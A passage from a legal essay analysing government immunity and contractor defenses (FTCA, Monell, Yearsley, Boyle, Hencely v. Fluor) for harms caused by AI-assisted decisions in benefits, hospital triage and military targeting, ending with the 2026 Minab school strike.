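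The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context and help explain the choices. McMahon answered that "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", because the government had chosen ChatGPT as its instrument (quoted by the SDNY Blog). She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

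This is a strong precedent against an agency that blames the computer, at least when its own officials chose the tool and wrote the question. It has little bearing on the provider's responsibility, because nobody sued OpenAI and the case did not depend on whether ChatGPT had malfunctioned. RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reported that the government had to withdraw its termination letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately. Some of the scholars said they had taken leave from their jobs because the grants required it, and withdrawing the letters does not replace the salaries they lost.

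### States and cities

States run many benefits programs, and they have their own sovereign immunity. Each state decides which injury suits to allow against itself and often caps the damages. An injured person cannot sue a state under Section 1983, because the Supreme Court has held that a state is not a "person" under that statute. A federal court can order state officials to obey federal law from now on. But in *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), a case about welfare payments that Illinois had wrongly withheld, the Supreme Court held that a federal court cannot make the state pay what it should have paid in the past.

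Cities and counties have neither this immunity nor qualified immunity, and people can sue them under section 1983. But in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not just because it employed the person who did wrong.

This rule can protect a city that has a good policy on paper. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police treated facial recognition only as a source of leads, so the detective appears to have broken department policy, which makes the city harder to hold responsible. Such policies are easy to adopt. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) has a template for police departments under which a facial recognition match alone does not justify an arrest.

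The injured person can respond that the city never trained its officers to follow the policy. A failure to train counts as a city's own policy if it shows "deliberate indifference" to people's rights, which is much worse than carelessness. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, describes a Nevada case that raises this issue. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Each one makes it harder for a police department to claim it did not know its officers needed training.

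Deliberately setting a low threshold helps a federal agency avoid liability under the discretionary function exception, because the choice is policy. Under *Monell*, however, the same choice by a city is the policy that the injured person needs to prove. Software might make this easier to prove, because a setting that applies to every case looks more like policy than one official's mistake does. The person must still show a violation of federal rights. Cutting off welfare payments without notice or a hearing violates the Constitution, but ordinary carelessness does not.

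### Should the government be immune?

One argument for immunity is that damages come out of public funds. If 600 people whom an agency wrongly accused each won $50,000, the government would pay $30 million that could have gone to benefits. But the harm exists whether or not anyone can sue, and immunity leaves the 600 people to bear all of it. If they could sue, 150 million taxpayers would pay 20 cents each for a program that is supposed to benefit all of them.

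The better argument for barring these suits is that voters should be able to remove whoever decides how many false accusations are acceptable to recover a given amount of public money. They cannot remove a federal judge, who also sees only one evicted recipient's case and not the rest of the budget. In *Varig Airlines*, the Supreme Court gave this as the purpose of the discretionary function exception, saying that Congress wanted to prevent "second-guessing" of political decisions through injury suits.

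The democratic argument supports protecting a threshold that the agency's leaders chose deliberately. It gives little support for protecting a default setting that nobody at the agency noticed, or an official who misread a wage, because no voter or elected official chose that mistake. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis*, a 1997 law review article, proposed a narrower exception that would fit the argument better, covering only decisions by officials who had the authority to consider policy and did so.

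Courts might struggle to find out what officials really considered, and agencies would learn to write a memo justifying every setting. But having to write the memo before switching on the system would at least make an agency estimate how many people it would wrongly accuse, and the recipient's lawyer could ask to see that estimate.

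## When is the supplier protected because it worked for the government?

The FTCA does not count contractors as part of the government, so the benefits recipient can sue the integrator or the provider much like any other company, usually under state law. The recipient must show that the company wronged them. Even then, the company may avoid liability by proving that it did what the government told it to, or built what the government ordered.

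### Claims against the companies

Negligence is the most obvious claim. The recipient has good evidence against the integrator, whose software dropped the pay period, and a much weaker case against the provider. Both companies would argue that the agency stopped the payments. Like the government, they could also object that the losses were purely financial.

Someone with a physical injury would not face that last problem. Suppose a federal veterans' hospital uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The model marks a message describing a stroke as routine, nobody reads it until the next day, and the patient never walks again. The patient could sue the companies for negligence and might add a claim under *product liability*, the law that makes sellers of defective products liable to people injured by them, even those who didn't buy the product.

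Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that how strict products liability law is depends on the defect. If a soda bottle explodes because of a hairline crack that other bottles don't have, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. If the design itself is dangerous, most courts weigh its benefits against its risks, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. They also apply a reasonableness test to missing warnings.

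The patient could hardly blame the missed stroke on a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, because every copy of a model is identical. They would have to argue that the provider could have built a safer model or should have warned the hospital. A product claim would still help, because the patient could focus on what the model does without having to reconstruct what happened inside the company.

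### Is a model a product?

A court might dismiss the product claim at the start, because courts have traditionally applied product liability law to physical objects, not to services or advice. In New Jersey, a man released before trial allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers three days later, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation responsible for the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that helps the state's judges estimate whether a defendant will flee or endanger the public. She lost in the Third Circuit in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020).

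New Jersey's statute does not define "product", so the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, used a standard legal definition, under which a product is a tangible good distributed commercially or something sufficiently similar. The foundation did not distribute its formula commercially, and the mother did not dispute this. The court also held that a formula is nothing like a tangible good. It agreed with the trial judge that information and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free speech concerns.

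A company that sells its model could not rely on the point about commercial distribution, but it could rely on the one about recommendations, since "read this message later" is a recommendation. However, the opinion does not bind later courts, interprets only one state's statute, and does not address whether a careless designer of such a formula could be liable for negligence.

The trial judge had also doubted that the formula caused the murder. According to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), a statement from the foundation's side, the judge said the tool "merely informs" the decision to release someone. The Third Circuit did not rule on that question. Suppliers can make the same argument whenever an official makes the final decision, but it is far more convincing when that official is a judge who holds a hearing than when it is a benefits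 official who has 48 seconds per flag.

A federal judge in Florida took a different view of software in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a company's chatbots for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge rejected the company's argument that it could not be strictly liable because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The ruling treats the app as a product only so far as the claims concern defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions in it, as quoted in AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*.

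The hospital patient would therefore do better to challenge how the system works than what it wrote, because the word "routine" on the screen looks more like expression. The patient could argue, for example, that the system had no way of passing an unclear message to a nurse.

According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge in *Garcia* also held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had allegedly taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A provider that helps an integrator adapt a model, as Anthropic did for the CDC, may therefore take on more risk than one that only sells access.

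No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The judge refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and Character.AI has since settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). Other cases raise the question again. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. In a separate case that April, a federal judge declined to dismiss or pause strict liability claims against the company, but Courthouse News reported that the dispute was about a parallel case in state court, not whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argued that it is not a product when it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

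In another suicide case, Google objects that a chatbot's outputs are too changeable for product liability law, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Sharkey would let a claim proceed if the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and thinks the scale of harm AI can cause justifies calling it a product. Scale can't be the only test, since a best-selling book of bad medical advice also reaches millions of people. But a model that misreads the same kind of message in every hospital is more like a badly designed car part than one doctor's mistake.

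### Doing what the government ordered

If the patient or the benefits recipient has a good claim, the company might raise the *Yearsley defense*, arguing that it did what the government lawfully authorized and directed.

The Yearsley doctrine is named after *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a construction company to build dikes to redirect the Missouri River and make it easier to navigate. As expected, the river washed away about 95 acres of the Yearsley family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because a contractor acting for the government is liable only if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to grant that authority. Neither was true here.

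After the ruling, the family could still seek compensation from the government for taking their land. A person harmed by an AI-assisted decision often has no such claim. If the discretionary function exception protects the agency and *Yearsley* protects the company, that person gets no compensation from either.

The Court held in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that working for the government does not by itself protect a contractor. The Navy had hired the advertising agency Campbell-Ewald to text recruiting messages only to people who had agreed to receive them. Jose Gomez said he got one without agreeing to it, which would violate federal law. Campbell-Ewald claimed the Navy's immunity. The Court ruled that contractors do not share the government's complete immunity, and that a contractor has no such protection if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.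 Campbell-Ewald could be liable even though another company had put together the list of phone numbers.

The integrator in the benefits example would have trouble with this defense because nobody at the agency told it to drop the pay period. It would have a better argument if the contract had required it to build a system that automatically stops payments for every score above 90, and the recipient complained about the lack of human review. Even then, the requirement would have to be lawful. If the law entitled recipients to notice before losing benefits, the agency could not authorize the integrator to cut them off without it. The provider has an even weaker case for protection under *Yearsley*, because the agency usually gives no directions about training.

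### *GEO Group v. Menocal*

On February 25, 2026, the Supreme Court decided what kind of protection *Yearsley* gives, in a case that did not involve software. GEO Group runs a private detention center in Aurora, Colorado, for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which holds people there while it tries to deport them. Alejandro Menocal was held there in 2014 and soon sued on behalf of the other detainees. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026) puts their number at about 60,000.

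Justice Kagan's opinion in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026) describes two work policies that reduced GEO's labor costs. Detainees had to clean all the common areas without pay, and those who refused faced increasing punishments, up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Detainees could also do other work, such as cooking and laundry, for a dollar a day. Menocal said the cleaning policy violated a federal ban on forced labor, and that the dollar-a-day program unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law.

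GEO replied that ICE had authorized and directed both policies through its contract. The trial judge found no such instruction in the contract. GEO had developed the rules itself and had gone far beyond what the contract required, so *Yearsley* did not protect it and the case had to go to trial.

GEO wanted to appeal before the trial. In federal court, a party usually has to wait until the case is over, but some immunities are an exception because a right not to stand trial is lost once the trial takes place. GEO therefore argued that *Yearsley* let it share the government's immunity. In its June 2025 order taking the case, the Supreme Court noted that the appeals courts had split five to three on whether contractors could appeal early.

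All nine justices ruled against GEO. Kagan explained that a contractor using *Yearsley* has to show that it obeyed the law, which someone with immunity need not do. The contractor loses the protection if the government's order was illegal or if the contractor went beyond a legal one. *Yearsley* is therefore "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit", and GEO would have to go through the trial first. Kagan added that the government's immunity has never passed to those who act in its name.

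Justice Alito agreed with the result but found this reasoning too simple, because police officers can appeal early over qualified immunity even though that protection often depends on whether they broke the law. His own reason was that making contractors wait to appeal would not damage any important public interest.

The United States supported the detainees, even though ICE was GEO's customer and a contractor that has to pay damages may raise its prices. It agreed with Menocal that *Yearsley* gives a contractor only a way to show that it followed the law. One likely reason is that the government wants to keep control of its own immunity. It can decide when to waive that immunity, but it would have no say if a company could claim it after ignoring the government's instructions.

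The case can now go to trial or settle, according to *Legal Accountability for Private Prison Companies Operating ICE Detention Facilities* (2026). Illinois Lawyer Now's *When Can a Defendant Immediately Appeal a Denied Defense in Federal Court* (2026) says the decision matters mainly for the timing of appeals and the leverage that timing gives each side.

A hypothetical case shows how the leverage works. Suppose a patient sues an integrator for $10 million. The patient has an even chance of winning at trial, the trial would cost each side $2 million, and an appeals court has a 40 percent chance of accepting the integrator's *Yearsley* defense. If the integrator can appeal before trial, it has a 60 percent chance of facing a trial with an expected cost of $7 million, so it should pay up to $4.2 million to settle. If it can appeal only after trial, it will spend $2 million on the trial and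 have a 30 percent chance of owing $10 million, so it should pay up to $5 million.

But the patient's position gets worse too, because they might pay for a trial, win it and then lose the appeal. The lowest offer they should accept drops from $1.8 million with an early appeal to $1 million without one. Without an early appeal, both sides have more reason to settle, and the middle of the settlement range stays at $3 million.

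The ruling probably helps injured people more by saving time than by changing the price. GEO's early appeal delayed the trial for more than three years, and a wait that long is harder on someone who can't work than on a company. Companies also worry about trials for reasons not included in the arithmetic, such as having to explain in public why they skipped a test.

Under *Menocal*, a contractor can still avoid a trial if the judge accepts its defense beforehand. But in *Menocal* the two sides had exchanged evidence before the judge considered the defense, so a model provider in the same position might have to hand over its internal test results even if it then won.

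### The helicopter hatch

A supplier that built something for the government, rather than simply carrying out its orders, is more likely to argue that the government approved the precise design feature that caused the harm. This is called the *Boyle defense*, after the U.S. Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In April 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, saying that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

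Although no statute protected Sikorsky, Justice Scalia wrote for five of the nine justices that federal law can displace, or preempt, state injury law in such cases. He reasoned that if suppliers were liable for injuries caused by designs the government ordered, they would refuse to build them or charge more. But he thought this was not enough by itself, and that state law gives way only if it significantly conflicts with a federal policy or interest.

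Scalia gave two examples of cases without such a conflict. In the first, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still deliver the promised cooling. In the second, the government orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outward. The supplier delivers exactly what the government ordered, but the government has no significant interest in which way the hatches open.

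A conflict arises when an official has actually weighed the design. Choosing military equipment means trading safety against things like combat effectiveness, and Congress had used the discretionary function exception to keep courts from second-guessing such choices. Scalia saw little sense in protecting the government's choice when it builds the equipment itself but not when it pays a company to build it.

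Under *Boyle*, the supplier of military equipment avoids liability for a design defect if the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the United States of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The first two conditions ensure that a government official, and not only the supplier, considered the design feature. Without the third, a supplier would have a reason to hide known dangers, since a warning might lose it the contract and hiding them would not make it liable. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could have found against the supplier, Sikorsky, under these conditions. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, a later case from a war zone, the Court confirmed that *Boyle* protects only conduct that the government directed.

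Justice Brennan, in a dissent that two other justices joined, thought the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The defense would then protect a supplier that had missed the problem, even if any competent engineer would have caught it. Brennan also noted that Congress had repeatedly considered bills to protect contractors and passed none of them. Congress has since granted contractors defenses in some fields. If the helicopter had crashed three miles farther from shore, Boyle's family could have sued under a federal statute that covered deaths farther out at sea.

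Brennan also disputed the economic argument. Liability is supposed to make manufacturers prevent any injury that would cost more than preventing it. If liability does this, the government loses fewer helicopters and pilots, and may save more than it pays in higher prices.

Lower courts have answered part of the dissent. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that a signature without any real review is not approval. But courts disagree about whether *Boyle* reaches beyond the military. The appeals court for the western states limited it to military equipment in *Nielsen v. George Diamond Vogel Paint* (1990), while the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, applied it to an ambulance built for a civilian agency in *Carley v. Wheeled Coach* (1993). A company that supplied the veterans'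 hospital might therefore have the defense in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco. If it sold the same system to a city, it normally could not use the defense in either place, because the defense rests on a federal interest.

### A model bought as sold

An agency picks a commercial model by name and version, much as it might order a helicopter by model number. Nobody in the government considered how the model should read a patient's message, so no official's judgment needs protecting. In the *Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused the government contractor defense to companies that had sold the military goods similar to those sold to ordinary buyers. A provider that sells one model to hospitals, banks and the government is in a similar position. It also faces the risk of lawsuits from patients at private hospitals, and there seems to be little reason to treat its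 government sales differently.

Testing whether a model is good enough to buy is different from deciding how it should behave. The provider might point out that the government examines a model much more closely than a buyer of stock helicopters would, as the Defense Department does when it tests each new version of Claude. But the government hasn't approved the way the model handles messages about strokes if nobody tested it on them.

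This could change after the purchase. In *Lewis v. Babcock Industries* (1993), the Air Force learned that a cable in a fighter plane's escape system corroded, then ordered the same cable again. The appeals court in New York treated the new order as approval. If the hospital learns that the model misses strokes when patients describe them in slang, and renews the contract without asking for a change, the provider has a much better defense against a claim by the next patient. The renewal would have to be a deliberate choice by someone who knew about the problem.

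Under *Gaubert*, the agency may be immune even if nobody there thought about the integrator's default threshold, but to use the *Boyle* defense, the integrator has to show that an official considered it. The recipient may therefore be able to sue the integrator over the threshold but not the agency, which gives the integrator a good reason to get the agency to review it.

### A model tuned for one agency

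A company can also *tune* a model, that is, train it further on examples from a particular job. An agency that orders tuning usually takes part in it, and may supply old files, say which mistakes matter most and reject early versions. The integrator might therefore claim the defense for the whole system, but *Boyle* applies to the feature that caused the harm.

Say that the hospital's nurses can answer only 50 urgent messages a day, out of 1,000, and the contract limits the system to marking 50 as urgent. In testing, the system catches 18 of the 20 real emergencies within that limit. It would have to mark 120 messages to catch all 20. The hospital's managers see these results and accept them. The system later misses a patient's stroke, and the patient sues, arguing that it should have marked more messages. The integrator could not have made it do so without breaking the contract. This is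 about as close as software can get to the helicopter hatch in *Boyle*, and the integrator should win if the court applies that case to civilian agencies at all.

Suppose the system missed another patient's stroke because it handles Spanish badly, and the contract did not mention languages. The integrator could have fixed this within the 50-message limit the hospital approved. Because the hospital never approved the poor Spanish, the integrator should lose the defense for this patient, even though the same contract covers both patients.

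The defense also depends on where the flaw came from. If the model was already bad at Spanish when the provider delivered it, and tuning did not affect the problem, the provider is still the seller of a stock model and can't rely on the hospital's approval of the integrator's changes. But a supplier does not lose the defense by helping with the design. Boyle's father had proposed a rule that would have made the defense harder to claim for suppliers who took a real part in the design, and the Court rejected it because it would discourage them from helping.

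It is harder to write a good warning for a model than for a hatch. The hospital learns nothing from a general notice that the model "can make mistakes." If the provider found in its own tests that the model often misses strokes described in slang, it should pass that on. Under *Boyle*, the question is whether the supplier warned the United States, so a provider that may have told only the integrator should make sure that the agency gets the warning.

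The duty to disclose covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, which gives a company a reason not to look for them. A provider that never tests its model on medical messages has nothing to disclose. This hardly matters for a stock model, because the provider lacks the approval it needs for protection anyway. It is a real weakness for a tuned model, but agencies could reduce it by requiring the tests in the contract.

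### What would a precise specification be?

A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers did not choose most of them individually. No drawing shows how a model will behave in the way that a drawing of a hatch shows which way it opens.

Those numbers are extremely precise, and an agency could approve them by accepting one exact version of the model, but nobody can read them. An official who signs off on them knows less about how the product will behave than one who glances at a drawing, so this is a clearer case of Brennan's rubber stamp. The agency would learn more by approving the training data and methods, though it still could not work out from them how the model will answer a particular patient. Written instructions, such as "mark any message that mentions sudden weakness as urgent", are easy to read, but a model does not always follow them.

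The remaining option is for the contract to specify measured behavior. It could require the system to catch at least 90 percent of emergencies on an agreed set of 2,000 messages while marking no more than 5 percent of all messages as urgent. Both sides can check this, and it settles in advance what conformity means, which is otherwise unclear. A system can miss a stroke and still conform to this standard. If the contract instead required the system never to miss an emergency, every missed stroke would be a breach, and the supplier would have no defense against the resulting claim.

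The supplier's best argument builds on this. An agency cannot buy a model that makes no mistakes, so it has to decide how many of each kind to accept, and that is clearly a policy judgment. Officials who have seen the model's error rates on their own files have considered the risk more directly than most officials who approve a design drawing. If a jury can then hold the supplier liable by calling the agreed error rate a defect, it is second-guessing those officials, and suppliers will raise their prices or stop bidding. *Boyle* requires "reasonably precise" specifications, and a measured error rate is as precise as this technology allows.

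The patient can answer that a required accuracy is like the required cooling capacity in Scalia's air conditioner example, because it tells the supplier what to achieve but not how. If a better choice of training examples would have caught this stroke and still met every number in the contract, then state law required nothing that the contract prohibited. The hospital agreed that the system could miss one emergency in ten, but it could not have weighed or agreed to a pattern of missing patients who write in Spanish, because nobody had shown it that pattern.

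The patient's argument is better for most errors because it follows from what *Boyle* was meant to protect. An error rate should protect the supplier only when it made the harmful result unavoidable, as the limit of 50 urgent messages did. The test would be whether the supplier could have prevented the patient's injury and still delivered what the contract required.

That test would be expensive to apply. The patient would need an expert to train or tune another version of the model and show that it catches the stroke without failing elsewhere, since fixing one kind of error can make another more common. A large provider can afford this far more easily than a patient. But *Boyle* is a defense, so the supplier has to prove that it applies. If neither side can show whether a safer model would have satisfied the contract, the supplier should lose on that point.

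## What changes when the harm happens in war?

The hospital patient could at least consider suing both the government and the companies. Someone harmed in a war usually can't sue the government at all, so any compensation won in an American court has to come from a supplier. Until April 2026, several federal appeals courts made it nearly impossible to sue a supplier too.

### Three ways the government stays immune

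The FTCA does not allow claims that arise from the military's combatant activities in wartime, even if the harm resulted from carelessness. This applies whether or not the mistake involved policy, so the arguments that might help the benefits recipient get around the discretionary function exception would not work here.

A second exception covers every claim that arises in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), American drug agents had arranged for Mexicans to seize a doctor in Mexico and bring him to Texas. The doctor argued that his claim arose in the United States because the agents had planned the abduction there. The Supreme Court held that the exception bars any claim for an injury suffered abroad, wherever the wrongful act took place. If an analyst in Virginia mislabels a building in another country and a missile destroys it, the exception bars the claim.

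Members of the armed forces face a third bar, which the Supreme Court created in *Feres v. United States* (1950). One of the soldiers in that case had an operation in an Army hospital, and months later another surgeon found a 30-inch Army towel inside him. The Court held that the government is not liable to service members for injuries "incident to service", even when they happen far from any battlefield. Congress has since let service members file malpractice claims with the Defense Department, but they still can't take those claims to court.

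*Feres* also affects suppliers. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), a pilot sued the maker of a fighter plane's ejection system, and the maker wanted the government to cover whatever it had to pay. The Supreme Court rejected the maker's claim because it would have made the government pay indirectly for the pilot's injury. A supplier that compensates a service member may therefore have to pay for the military's share of the fault as well as its own, unless its contract provides otherwise.

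### An airliner and a prison

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's air defense system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. It correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

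Some of the families sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed both claims. It held that the combatant activities exception protected the government even though Congress had not declared war, and even if the crew had been careless in choosing its target. It extended *Boyle* to protect the companies, reasoning that the military owes no duty of care to the people it uses force against, and that suits against weapons makers would create such a duty indirectly. *Boyle* would have required the companies to show that the Navy had approved the feature the families complained about, but the court did not require this.

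The D.C. Circuit took this further in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009). Iraqis formerly held at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison near Baghdad, sued two companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators, alleging that the companies' employees had taken part in abusing them. The court ruled two to one for the companies. It held that state injury law does not apply to a contractor "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority", even if the military did not order the abuse. Judge Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that *Boyle* protects contractors who follow the government's orders, not those who break its rules.

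### The bombing at Bagram

Seventeen years later, most U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed with Garland in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, wore a suicide vest as he walked toward a race on the base. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb set off the bomb, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely's fractured skull and brain injuries left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far worse attack.

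The military wanted its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the local economy and stabilize the government. It had interviewed Nayeb, learned that he had once been involved with the Taliban, and cleared him to work anyway. A subcontractor of the American company Fluor then hired him to work in the vehicle yard. Fluor had to supervise him, and base rules required it to keep him in constant view whenever he left his work site.

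The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's supervisors were unsure who was in charge of Nayeb. They kept him on although he slept at work and disappeared without explanation. They also let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, nobody escorted him out at the end of his shift, and he moved around the base undetected for nearly an hour.

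Hencely couldn't sue the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts rejected the suit, using the same test as *Saleh*. They thought it made no difference that Fluor might have violated the military's instructions.

On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision blocked the suit, and that the combatant activities exception protects the government, not its contractors. *Boyle* did not help Fluor, because the military had told it to hire Afghans but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner in *Boyle* because both left the method to the company. State injury claims can therefore go ahead if the government neither ordered nor authorized what the contractor did.

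Thomas also rejected the argument that the Constitution's war powers alone rule out such suits. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court had made a Navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship during an undeclared war with France. He was following orders, but the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed.

Justice Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and by Justice Kavanaugh, who had been in the *Saleh* majority. Alito argued that the Constitution gives war entirely to the federal government, so state injury law has no place in it. He also worried about the trial, because Fluor had said it would blame the military, which would not be in court to answer. A jury might then have to decide whether it was reasonable to clear a former Taliban member, and lawyers could demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. The court might even have to apply Afghan law, since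 South Carolina usually uses the law of the place where the injury happened.

Alito is probably right about how the trial will go. But to spare the military from having its decisions examined, his rule would protect a company that allegedly broke the military's own safety rules. Courts have narrower ways to protect secrets, and Congress could pass a statute if those prove inadequate.

Hencely still has to prove negligence. If he does, Alito noted, South Carolina law could make Fluor pay all of his compensation, even if the military was also at fault. If a jury put his losses at $10 million and found the military 80 percent to blame, Fluor could owe the full $10 million. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, Fluor would owe $2 million and Hencely would bear the other $8 million. The military pays nothing directly in either case, but it may pay later through higher prices,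 since Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider how they price their work.

### What is left of *Koohi* and *Saleh*

The test from *Saleh* is no longer good law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). A company whose interrogators abused prisoners would now have to show that the military had ordered or authorized the abuse. If it relied on *Yearsley*, it would also have to show that the military could lawfully order or authorize it.

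*Koohi* is harder to assess, because neither the majority nor the dissent in *Hencely* cites it. The Court left some room for a wartime defense by assuming, without deciding, that state law might give way when the act "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". Shooting at Flight 655 was the military's decision, so a claim that really attacks that decision should still fail, whoever the defendant is. But a claim that Aegis displayed altitude badly challenges the design. If the Navy approved that part of the design, the companies could use the ordinary *Boyle* defense. If it didn't, *Koohi*'s broader idea that nobody owes a duty of care in combat now seems to offer them little protection.

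The same division would apply to AI that helps select targets. The military decides whether to strike a building. But the supplier may have chosen a screen that doesn't show the date of the satellite photograph, and it would have trouble arguing that this choice was the military's unless an officer had considered it.

Thomas also distinguished *Boyle*'s contract, which was for goods, from Fluor's, which was for services. Claude Gov is closer to goods, because the provider can't access or change it after delivery. A hosted model is closer to a service, because the provider keeps running it, monitors its use and maintains its filters. If the provider promised to keep a filter on and let it lapse, that would closely resemble Fluor's failure to watch Nayeb.

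Labeling a hosted model a service or equipment has only a limited effect, because either way the provider's defense requires that the government chose or authorized what went wrong. The label could still create a conflict for the provider, which would want to call the model a service when sued for selling a defective product and equipment when claiming the *Boyle* defense. The Defense Department told contractors in 2008 that *Boyle* does not cover services, so the provider of a hosted model would probably have to rely on *Yearsley*. That would be difficult, because the government seldom directs how a provider maintains its filters.

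### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base that American forces were also attacking.

Sources disagree about how many people died. In March, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, citing Iranian officials, while a *Washington Post* report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175, citing Iranian state media. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180. O'Connor's count in November was 156, including 120 children, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported 123 children. The research group Airwars, which publishes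 the names and ages of the dead, counts more than 100 schoolchildren.

The United States has not published any official findings. By mid-March, a preliminary assessment had found it at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, submitted a first version of the full report in April and that Central Command has held it since, KEYT reported. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report, according to Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon had not released it as of November 26.

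The public therefore knows about the causes mostly from unnamed officials. Several of them described the unreleased review to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of the administration, summarizes what they said. American databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. In the benefits example, too, the correct information was stored in a place the software didn't search.

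The officials also said that staff cuts had shrunk Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the strike.

Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and suggested which unit should strike each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not flag the school. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the targets at once, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

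Maven used Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The government also said in a lawsuit that it had used xAI's Grok for strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, 2026). Neither report shows that a language model handled the file on the school.

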